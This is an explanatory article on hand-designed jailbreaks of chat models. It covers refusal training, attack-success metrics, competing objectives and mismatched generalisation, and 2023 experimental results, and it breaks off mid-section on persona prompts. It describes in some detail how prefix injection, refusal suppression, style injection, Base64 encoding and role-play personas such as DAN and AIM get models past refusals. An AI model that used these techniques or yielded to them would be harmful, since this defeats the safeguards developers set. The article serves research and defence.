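# Hand-Designed Jailbreaks of Language Models: Competing Objectives and Persuasive Framing

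## Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models to act as chat assistants and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A restricted behaviour is anything a developer has trained a model not to do. A jailbreak is a changed version of a refused request that gets the model to answer the original one.

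Hand-designed jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose by a person guessing how the model will react, unlike the gibberish-looking prompts that some search algorithms produce. They work in two broad ways. The first sets the model's other trained goals, such as obeying instructions, against its training to refuse. The second, semantic inducement, changes what the request appears to be, who seems to be asking, or what the answer seems to be for. Both rely on the fact that a chat model learns its behaviors in stages and usually learns to refuse late in training.

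### How a chat model learns to refuse

Pretraining comes first and takes up most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that concentrated on mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these early stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training, which left roughly nine for everything else, including instruction following and refusals.

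A pretrained model continues text, which is a different job from helping somebody. Given a question it may answer, or it may add four more questions, since web pages do both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to close this gap with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Their method had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning).
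2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The team used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, far less data than pretraining. This was still enough for contractors to prefer the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

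Refusal training mostly reuses the same methods with different examples. In the imitation step, developers include harmful requests together with refusals. In the preference step, they show the model a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request and mark the refusal as better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, gets such pairs from the model's own output by sampling three answers to a harmful prompt and making a pair if the model both refused and complied. Its training data also includes short harmless requests with the same sentence frame as the harmful ones. Without them, short "write" and "explain" requests in the safety data would appear almost only with refusals. This matters for jailbreaks because a model that learns to refuse from examples may pick up on the wording of a request as well as its harm.

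Safety training works on plainly worded requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The pretrained model gave an unsafe answer to 39.0% of them. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and was 3.9% at the end of training. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate rose more after fine-tuning, from 4.8% to 9.8% at the end of training.

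Refusals can fade when later training contains little safety data, as Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Mid-Training*. Developers still do most safety training after pretraining, but some newer work moves it earlier. Zhao and colleagues mixed reasoning about harm with reasoning about ordinary tasks in the midtraining data for three Qwen3 base models. Average success rates for harmful requests fell from 25–34% to 5–8%, and much of the improvement remained after later training on general data alone.

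Starting safety training earlier does not remove the overlap between examples of helpfulness and examples of harm. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the training as a problem with several objectives, in which the model has to trade usefulness off against harm because some answers are both useful to the person asking and harmful.

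### What counts as a refusal

The simplest refusal is a one-sentence apology, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call a hard refusal in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI used to train models to comply in full with prompts classed as safe and to decline those classed as unsafe. This was a problem because the model had to infer the asker's intent from the wording. The OpenAI team gave o3, which was trained this way, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. It answered the one that read like an engineering calculation and refused the one that read like a demand for instructions.

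For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training method it calls safe-completions, which assesses the safety of the answer instead of the question. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare apology gets little. The model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. Because refusal in such a model is partly a matter of degree, it is harder to say when a jailbreak has succeeded.

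### Requests, rewrites and outcomes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the definition of a jailbreak attack that later taxonomies build on. The attacker starts with a prompt *P* that asks for a restricted behaviour and that the model refuses, then submits a modified prompt *P′*. The attack succeeds if the response is an on-topic answer to *P*. The paper's running example of *P* is a mild one, asking what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. *P′* might wrap the question in a story or dictate the format of the reply, and in either case the attack succeeds if the model gives advice on cutting down stop signs.

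They sorted every response into one of three outcomes, which they gave silly names so that nobody would confuse a successful attack with a successful defence.

- "Good Bot" is a refusal. It includes responses that decline the harmful part of *P′* and answer only the harmless remainder.
- "Bad Bot" is compliance, meaning an on-topic answer to *P*. The detailed labelling rules add that the answer must also be harmful.
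- "Unclear" is everything else. The model may have misunderstood *P′*, or it may have drifted off topic, as when a question about bombs yields a recipe for bath bombs.

These rules ignore accuracy, so a confident answer with the wrong facts can count as a successful jailbreak. Under the same rules, a safe-completion that gives a general overview and leaves out the details should be labeled "Good Bot", provided the overview is harmless. A grader who checks only whether the response is on topic would label it "Bad Bot".

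Alongside this definition, Wei and colleagues assumed that the attacker has black-box access. Such an attacker can type into a chat window and read the replies, but cannot see the model's weights or training data, change the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or edit earlier messages. The attacker may be adaptive, choosing the next *P′* based on how the model answered the last one. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model, and can use them for calculations on the model's internals. A cruder white-box method is to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue from there. Peláez-González and colleagues note that anyone who runs the model can do this, whereas commercial providers usually block it. A black-box attacker can only ask the model to begin its answer with those words.

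The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{n}{m}$$

Here *m* is the number of attempts and *n* the number that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and the success rate depends on which is used. Wei and colleagues read and labelled the outputs themselves. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* and described how to determine success as an open question.

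Reported success rates also depend on how successes are counted. On Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues' best single method worked on 84% of 32 requests, but the rate rose to 100% when they counted a request as broken if any of 28 methods worked. Chu and colleagues generally counted one response per attempt, but for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings, they drew 50 responses and counted a success if any of them qualified.

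A high attack success rate (ASR) also means little without the rate for unmodified requests. Chu and colleagues put their 160 forbidden questions to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and recorded an ASR of 31%. Most of those successes do not count as jailbreaks under the definition in *Jailbroken*, because there was no refusal to overcome. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their larger test set by keeping only the 317 prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when the prompts were unmodified.

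### Fluent prose and machine-optimised strings

This definition does not restrict what *P′* looks like. An automated attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that raises the probability of a compliant answer, and appends it to the request. The string is mostly nonsense to a human reader, while a role-play prompt reads like something a person might send for innocent reasons.

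In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) use this contrast to define semantic jailbreaks. A jailbreak is semantic if it is fluent language with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text and contains no short fragment whose removal would make it fail.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text *x* of *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \left(p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

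where $p_1$ is the probability that a reference model gives to the first token, $p_2$ the probability it gives to the second after reading the first, and so on to the end. Pratap and colleagues write the same quantity with logarithms, as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20, as though it were guessing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. At that level the typical token had less than a one in a thousand chance of coming next.

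A harmless restriction illustrates the second condition. Suppose a model will not reveal how a certain novel ends. An optimised attack would add a string of odd tokens to the end of the plain question, and deleting that string would leave only the question the model refuses. A semantic attack might instead frame the request as a scene in which two librarians who have both read the book argue over its last chapter. The request is then part of the scene itself, so cutting a phrase here or there leaves it intact.

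The definition classifies jailbreaks by their text, whether a person or a program wrote it. Pratap and colleagues list PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, as a token-level attack. But PAIR produces prose, much of which would probably pass both of their tests. Conversely, people have long pasted in requests in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits, and these jailbreaks are hand-designed but not fluent. Some fluent hand-designed jailbreaks also fail the second test. An instruction to open the answer with a particular cheerful phrase is good English, but a filter could cut that one sentence and leave the refused request behind. The purest semantic jailbreaks rebuild the whole request around a different speaker, setting or purpose.

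Many researchers call hand-designed jailbreaks "heuristic" because a person builds them from a rule of thumb about model behaviour. Chu and colleagues, whose benchmark is also called JailbreakRadar, instead use "heuristic-based" for algorithms that improve prompts by mutation, random search or genetic selection. They call prompts written by people "human-based". The two categories are linked, since the search algorithms in their heuristic class need human-written jailbreaks as starting points.

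### From DAN to taxonomies

Hand-designed jailbreaks began as a pastime. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a Reddit user posted a prompt to make it play DAN, a character who could "Do Anything Now", and variants spread quickly. By the spring of 2023, the website jailbreakchat.com was collecting such prompts and ranking them by votes. Wei and colleagues tested four of the most popular alongside their own methods, and proposed that jailbreaks work because of competing objectives and because refusal training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Larger comparisons followed, including one by Chu and colleagues of 17 attack methods on eight models. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 master's students in Rome each attack an Italian model for two hours, labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand, and grouped the techniques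 into seven families by mechanism. People kept sharing prompts, and in 2026 Pratap and colleagues could draw on more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, for a test set of 100 jailbreaks.

The main families of fluent, hand-designed jailbreaks differ in which part of the request they change. The right-hand column gives the trained tendency that each is thought to exploit. Most of these entries are hypotheses about the model, not direct observations.

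| Family | What changes | Trained tendency it appeals to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints on the answer | How the reply must begin, or which words it may use | Following harmless instructions, then continuing consistently |
| Role-play and fiction | Who is speaking, or whether the events are real | Staying in character and continuing a story |
| Claimed privilege | The authority of the user, or the mode the model is supposedly in | Deferring to developers and administrators |
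| Restatement | The style, tense or stated purpose of the request | Answering ordinary questions that resemble it |
| Persuasion | The reasons offered for complying | Patterns of social influence in human dialogue |
| Gradual escalation | How much of the request each message contains | Staying consistent with the conversation so far |

Jailbreak prompts rarely use only one technique. For example, AIM, which ranked second by votes on jailbreakchat.com in April 2023, assigned the model a role, gave instructions about the character's morals, and required a fixed label at the start of each answer.

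## How competing objectives outweigh a refusal

A chat model learns to continue text, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and for most prompts these behaviours do not conflict. Wei and colleagues proposed that many jailbreaks deliberately create a conflict, which they called competing objectives. The attacker words the prompt so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or writing implausible text, and the model complies instead. Wei and colleagues also proposed a second explanation, mismatched generalisation, for prompts that a model can understand but that look nothing like the examples from which it learned to refuse.

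### Where the conflict enters training

Wei and colleagues pointed to the training objective of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had published and on which, they wrote, GPT-4 was based. In the reinforcement learning step, Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

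Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response *y* after prompt *x*, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The objective has three parts.

- The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the response.
- The second part is a penalty for change. $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and the logarithm is positive wherever the new model makes a response likelier than the old one did. Averaged over the new model's responses, it gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets its strength.
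- The last part rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, with weight γ. Ouyang and colleagues added it because the model had become worse at public language benchmarks.

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests has to give refusals a higher reward than answers. But the reward also favors helpfulness, and the other two parts of the training objective pull the model back towards its earlier behavior.

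Without the pretraining part, the best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the old model's odds of answering rather than refusing by a factor that depends on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is one in a thousand. If the old model was as likely to answer as to refuse, the new one answers about once in a thousand attempts. If someone rewords the request so that the old model would have favoured answering by a thousand to one, and the reward gap stays the same, the new model is as likely to answer as to refuse. The rewording may also shrink the gap, because the reward model's scores depend on the prompt too.

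Wei and colleagues described the penalty as a pull towards the base model, but in InstructGPT it pulls towards the fine-tuned model, which may already refuse often if its developer included refusals in the fine-tuning data. InstructGPT had little refusal training. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training and reported that the model would usually follow an instruction even if doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that the pretraining term might make some bad behaviour more likely where the pretraining data contained it. The equation therefore shows where a conflict could arise in models trained this way, but how strong that conflict was in GPT-4 depended on rewards and weights that outside researchers could not see.

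### Openings, banned words and odd styles

Wei and colleagues built three kinds of jailbreak from this idea. The example is again a model that will not reveal how a certain novel ends.

Prefix injection adds an instruction to begin the reply with a particular phrase, such as a cheerful agreement to help. The model tends to comply, since people often ask for a particular opening and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue from that phrase, and a refusal has become unlikely because enthusiastic agreement is rarely followed immediately by a refusal in the pretraining text.

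The chance of a spoiler is the chance of each kind of opening multiplied by the chance that a spoiler follows it:

$$P(\text{spoiler}) = P(\text{opens without refusing})\cdot P(\text{spoiler}\mid \text{that opening}) + P(\text{opens with a refusal})\cdot P(\text{spoiler}\mid \text{refusal})$$

All the numbers below are invented, and the chance of a spoiler after a refusal is 0.01 throughout.

| Prompt | Opens without refusing | Spoiler after that opening | Spoiler overall |
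| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Must open with cheerful agreement | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Must open with "Hello!" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The greeting is the easiest instruction to obey, but it doesn't help the jailbreak because a refusal follows "Hello!" as naturally as an answer does. The cheerful phrase does help, even though the hypothetical model usually ignores the instruction to use it.

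Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, came close to measuring the two steps separately. They wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, so the attack didn't depend on the model obeying an instruction to write it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an agreeable opening written into the reply succeeded 69% of the time, while the same words at the end of the user's prompt succeeded 2% of the time. They also tried ordinary prefix injection, in which the prompt only asks for an agreeable opening. Across two models and two sets of harmful requests, it succeeded at most 4% of the time, compared with 38–69% for forced openings. These models had become better at resisting the first step, the instruction to begin agreeably, but they often still gave a harmful answer once the opening was in place. Wang and colleagues think that safety-trained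 models have learned to ignore such instructions when they detect a malicious prompt.

Refusal suppression also targets the opening of the response, but it restricts the wording rather than dictating it. The attacker adds rules that exclude the usual ways of refusing, for instance by banning apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot". Each rule resembles an ordinary style instruction, which the model has learned to follow. Following the rules lowers the probability of the words that begin a typical refusal, and because probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of other openings rises.

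Suppose the model, asked about the novel, opens with "I cannot" 60% of the time, an apology 35%, some rarer refusal 2%, and an answer 3% (these numbers are also invented). If the rules make the first two openings twenty times less likely, they fall to 3% and 1.75%. The four figures now sum to 9.75%, so after rescaling, the answer has a 31% chance, even though the rules contain no request for an answer. Once the model has begun an answer, its tendency to continue text plausibly makes it more likely to finish than to reverse abruptly.

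In style injection, the prompt requires a writing style that doesn't suit the model's usual refusals. One version limited word length and banned punctuation. Another required JSON, a data format that programs use, with four words per entry. Refusals in 2023 were polished and rather formal, so a model that followed the style rule could not use its standard refusal. It could still refuse in short words, and GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 did so about three-quarters of the time.

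Some popular prompts of the time had the model refuse first, with a lecture on why the request was wrong, and then write a scripted sentence announcing that the lecture was over. An answer is the natural continuation of that sentence, so a reply that begins with a refusal can still end by complying.

### Most of the refusal is in the first few words

These constructions all assume that the first words of a reply largely determine the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this assumption on open models, where they could read the probabilities directly. They used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model from Google began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

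The researchers then took the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a refusal. When the reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretraining data evidently contained enough refusals for the models to learn how one continues. Safety training could therefore produce nearly all of its measured benefit by changing only the first few words of a reply.

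To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the chat models and the pretrained models and compared their predictions one token at a time, using KL divergence. The two disagreed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. With several words of a harmful answer already in place, the chat model expected roughly the same next word as a model that had never learned to refuse. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment, and describes its extreme case by splitting the probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* into its first token and the remainder:

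$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot \pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1)$$

If the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, the model never gives the harmful answer on its own, but forcing one token makes it give the whole answer. Real models were less extreme. When Qi and colleagues started Llama 2's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, but even with forty, the rate stayed below the pretrained model's 68.6% with no tokens supplied, so some of the safety training affected later tokens too.

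Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to a lack of training on replies that start to comply and then refuse. People who write example refusals don't write them that way. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the grader has no chance to penalise what would have followed. When they trained Llama 2 further on replies that start to comply and then break off, the success rate for five forced tokens dropped to 2.8%, which fits this explanation well.

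Later work looks for the cause in the mathematics of training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, for a fixed number of training steps and under its own assumptions, that both supervised fine-tuning and a common form of preference training change mainly the early tokens. The first update leaves predictions for later tokens close to those of the base model, which keeps the next update small there too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) puts more emphasis on the structure of the loss, in which early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction. That argument applies to all training by next-token prediction, so it does not fully explain on its own why refusals in particular depend so much on the early tokens.

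### Requests that refusal training never covered

Mismatched generalisation requires no conflict between goals. It arises because a model learns abilities from a vast range of text, while refusal training covers a much narrower range, mostly plain requests in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, an encoding that large models learn to read during pretraining. The models will follow instructions written in Base64, but their refusal training probably included no such instructions.

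Wei and colleagues encoded their requests in Base64 and asked for replies in Base64. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, complied with 3%, and 91% of its replies were labeled "Unclear" because it mostly could not decode Base64. In one published refusal, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request in English before declining it, as one would expect if its refusals depend on the request being in a familiar form.

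Testing a less capable model can help distinguish the two failure modes. Prefix injection requires only simple obedience, and it worked slightly more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (28%) than on GPT-4 (22%). The encoded requests needed the stronger model. Answer quality also helps distinguish the two. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) compared refusal rates with scores on StrongREJECT, a measure of how useful a harmful answer is. Many mismatched attacks scored much lower than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because ciphers and less common languages make the model's answers worse. The paper adds that such attacks may become more dangerous as models grow more fluent in these forms.

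Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation overlap. Wei and colleagues treated a demand for JSON as style injection, a form of competing objectives, but also listed unusual output formats such as JSON under mismatched generalisation. Similarly, a prompt full of rules against apologising creates a conflict of instructions, but early refusal training may also never have included prompts of that kind.

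Even Base64 is a mixed case. On GPT-4, encoding both the request and the reply worked 34% of the time, against 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the reply. If the only problem were that the model fails to recognise the request, encoding the reply should matter little. Wei and colleagues suggested that the first words of the reply steer the model towards or away from refusing, and that a partly encoded opening interferes with this, much as prefix injection does. They also concluded that the encoded request mattered more than the encoded reply, but this is less certain, because the gap between 9% and 6% is one request out of 32 and on Claude it ran the other way.

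### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in late April and early May 2023, starting with 32 harmful requests. Half were the full set of example harmful prompts in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The researchers adapted the other half from Anthropic's records of red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. The developers had therefore already used these or similar requests to make their models safer.

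The researchers put each request to the models in 30 ways, counting the unmodified version, and added one harmless question to check that a model could still follow the prompt. They set the sampling temperature to 0 so that the model always chose the most likely next token. They then tested the three most successful methods on the 317 held-out requests, which GPT-4 had generated and which they had not looked at while designing their attacks. Across both stages, they labelled 5,506 outputs by hand because many were in code or garbled.

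The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified request | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Prefix injection | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Prefix injection with "Hello!" | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Refusal suppression, rules inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Style injection (short words) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
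| Base64 request and reply | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| AIM | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Prefix, suppression and Base64 combined | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| The same plus style injection | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| The same plus a web-page format | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| At least one of 28 methods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The altered versions of the simple attacks are the most informative. On GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded 22% of the time when it dictated a gleeful opening but only 6% when it dictated "Hello!", which suggests that it doesn't work only by distracting the model with extra instructions. Refusal suppression's success rate fell from 25% to zero when its rules invited apologies and disclaimers instead of banning them.

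These comparisons use small samples. A rate of 0.22 is 7 requests out of 32, and 0.06 is 2. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. For refusal suppression, with 8 successes against none, the chance is about 0.5%. Both patterns also appeared on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 9 successes against 1 for prefix injection and 9 against 0 for refusal suppression, so the effect of the prefix is probably real too. Neither version of prefix injection succeeded on Claude.

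These comparisons show that the content of the instruction matters, but they can't show which part of training is responsible, because nobody outside the two companies could look inside the models or retrain them. Wei and colleagues accepted that their confirmation was indirect. Qi and colleagues' later measurements on open models are stronger evidence for the second step of the mechanism, in which the opening of a reply leads the rest to continue in the same way.

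Combining the simple attacks produced the highest success rates. The combination that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of requests there and 81% on Claude. A combination might do better because its parts reinforce each other, or merely because it gives the attacker several chances in one prompt. If prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 had succeeded independently, trying them one after another would have worked on about 62% of requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude. Using all three in one prompt worked on 56% and 66%, respectively. Combining these three therefore did no better than separate attempts would have on GPT-4, but noticeably better on Claude, even though one of them had failed every time on its own.

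Every combination in the table includes Base64, which is why they all failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also mix the two failure modes, so their success on other models supports the two hypotheses together but is little evidence about competing objectives alone.

The results held up on the 317 new requests. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, and at least one of the three methods worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Raising the temperature to 1, which lets the model choose less likely words, lowered the success rate with GPT-4 on the original 32 requests from 94% to 84%. In a small separate test, refusal suppression and style injection also got GPT-4 and Claude to invent personal details about themselves, which neither did when asked plainly, so the conflict is evidently not limited to harmful requests.

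Claude's results show that targeted training can make a model resist role-play prompts. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and AIM, which worked on three-quarters of the requests with GPT-4, failed on all of them with Claude. The paper's text gives a success rate of 0% for every role-play attack, although its table lists 9% for one variant, which added a rant and a dictated sentence. Claude also failed the harmless unicorn question under two of the four role-play prompts. It had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format as well as harmful content, a loss of helpfulness that one would expect if helpfulness and safety compete. Wei and colleagues still succeeded with 47% of the requests when they buried them among unrelated tasks.

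### Would a larger model do better?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve either problem. Training a bigger model on the same objective still involves trading safety against other goals. Scale could make mismatched generalisation worse, because refusal training may not cover each new ability. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but that a successor might.

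The paper's data support the second argument better than the first. Base64 attacks did appear with the stronger model, but AIM's success rate fell from 0.97 on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.75 on GPT-4, and another role-play prompt's fell from 0.66 to zero. GPT-4 had also received extensive safety training, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Comparing these two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of safety training.

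Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, made a more general case with a theorem. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They picture the model's output as a probability distribution over *n* complete responses, and count the model as jailbroken if the harmful ones together reach a small threshold probability. An attacker of strength ε can move the distribution by a distance of up to ε. The chance that such an attacker succeeds is then at least

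$$1 - \gamma_s\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The quantity *a* grows with the share of the *n* responses that are harmful, and $\gamma_s$ is the density of trained models in the region where the attacker cannot push them into harmful responses. Su and colleagues expect Φ to be close to 1, and the attacker's chances to be high, because a harmful answer can take a great many forms and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones.

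The formula does not depend on model size, and in that respect it is consistent with Wei and colleagues. The result relies heavily on its assumptions, however. One is that safety training makes harmful responses rarer but never eliminates them. Another is that rewording can move the model's output a useful distance, which is close to assuming that jailbreaks exist. And if training clusters models tightly enough in the safe region, $\gamma_s$ becomes so large that the bound drops to zero or below and guarantees nothing. Developers are trying to achieve exactly this, so the theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", overstates the result.

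Su and colleagues argue that the KL penalty preserves harmful answers by keeping the new model close to an old one that could still give them. In an experiment, they therefore changed the penalty for harmful requests, keeping the new model close to how the old one behaved when reminded to be ethical. Average attack success on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 42% to 37%, and success with human-written jailbreaks fell from 37% to 31%. The penalty seems to contribute, since changing it alone brought an improvement. But a drop of five or six points leaves most of the problem unexplained, though a single fixed reminder is a crude way to change what the penalty preserves.

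In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI had trained to rank system instructions above a user's and to reason about safety before answering. They combined three familiar elements: an educational comparison, an expert role and a demand that the model rate its own answer. The reported success rate rose from 14.3% for the comparison alone to 71.4% for all three.

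Those percentages are less precise than they look, because in the paper's breakdown they stand for one and five of seven categories of harm, although the test used 70 prompts. One pair of elements did as well as all three together, and the breakdown gives no separate result for the expert role or the self-rating. Shida and colleagues attribute the attack's success to mismatched generalisation, arguing that the model had learned to handle each trick alone but not in combination. They also suggest that the extra tasks overload its reasoning, but they did not test this with an equally demanding, harmless task. Elsewhere in the paper, they give educational framing as an example of competing objectives. The study is decent evidence that combined attacks still work despite newer training methods, but it covers only one model, so it cannot show whether model size matters.

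### What later models have changed

Wei and colleagues suggested that a full solution to competing objectives might have to start in pretraining, before the model forms other habits. The experiments with Qwen3's midtraining were a step in that direction. OpenAI's safe-completions instead change the reward by multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, so a very helpful answer cannot make up for a safety score of zero, as it could if the scores were added. This helps only where the grader recognises the danger, and it doesn't settle which behaviour the rest of the training objective favours.

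Instructions to open with a cheerful phrase are now a weak attack by themselves, as figures from Wang and colleagues indicate for models from 2023 and 2024. The shallow safety training behind this weakness has been harder to fix. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as confined almost entirely to the first few output tokens. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to refuse, but keeps that decision near the start of the reply. This spreads the differences from the model without safety training across the assessment, instead of concentrating them in a stock phrase that an attacker can displace.

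To address mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues proposed safety-capability parity, the principle that a model's safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model itself. A simple filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it, and even human reviewers may miss what a capable model can interpret. Two of the 30 methods in their experiment already used a language model to help disguise the request. When asked to obscure a prompt in a way it could still read, Claude v1.3 sometimes used Base64 without being told to.

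According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), separate classifiers that check the exchange between user and model have become the main safeguard in deployed systems, after proving more effective in extensive red teaming than refusal training or simpler filters. Even if a prompt gets the model to answer, a classifier may therefore stop the answer from reaching the user.

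## Role-play and fictional settings

People ask chatbots to play pirates and job interviewers for legitimate reasons, and some developers train their models to do it well. Role-play jailbreaks depend on the same ability. The user asks the model to answer as a character who wouldn't refuse, or to put the answer inside a story, on the premise that nothing in the story is real.

### The parts of a persona prompt

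A typical persona prompt has three parts. The example is again the model that will not reveal how a certain novel ends.

A role-play prompt starts by describing a character who follows different rules from the model's, such as a bookseller who tells every customer how every book ends. Playing a character is normally a harmless instruction, so the model's training to follow instructions encourages it to comply. Pretraining has the same effect, because the most likely next line after a description of an indiscreet bookseller is an indiscreet one.

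The prompt then tells the model to stay in character. The user may say that any reply in the model's ordinary voice counts as a slip and will bring a reminder, which makes a refusal look like a mistake in the game. This appeals to the model's tendency to accept corrections and stay consistent with the conversation.

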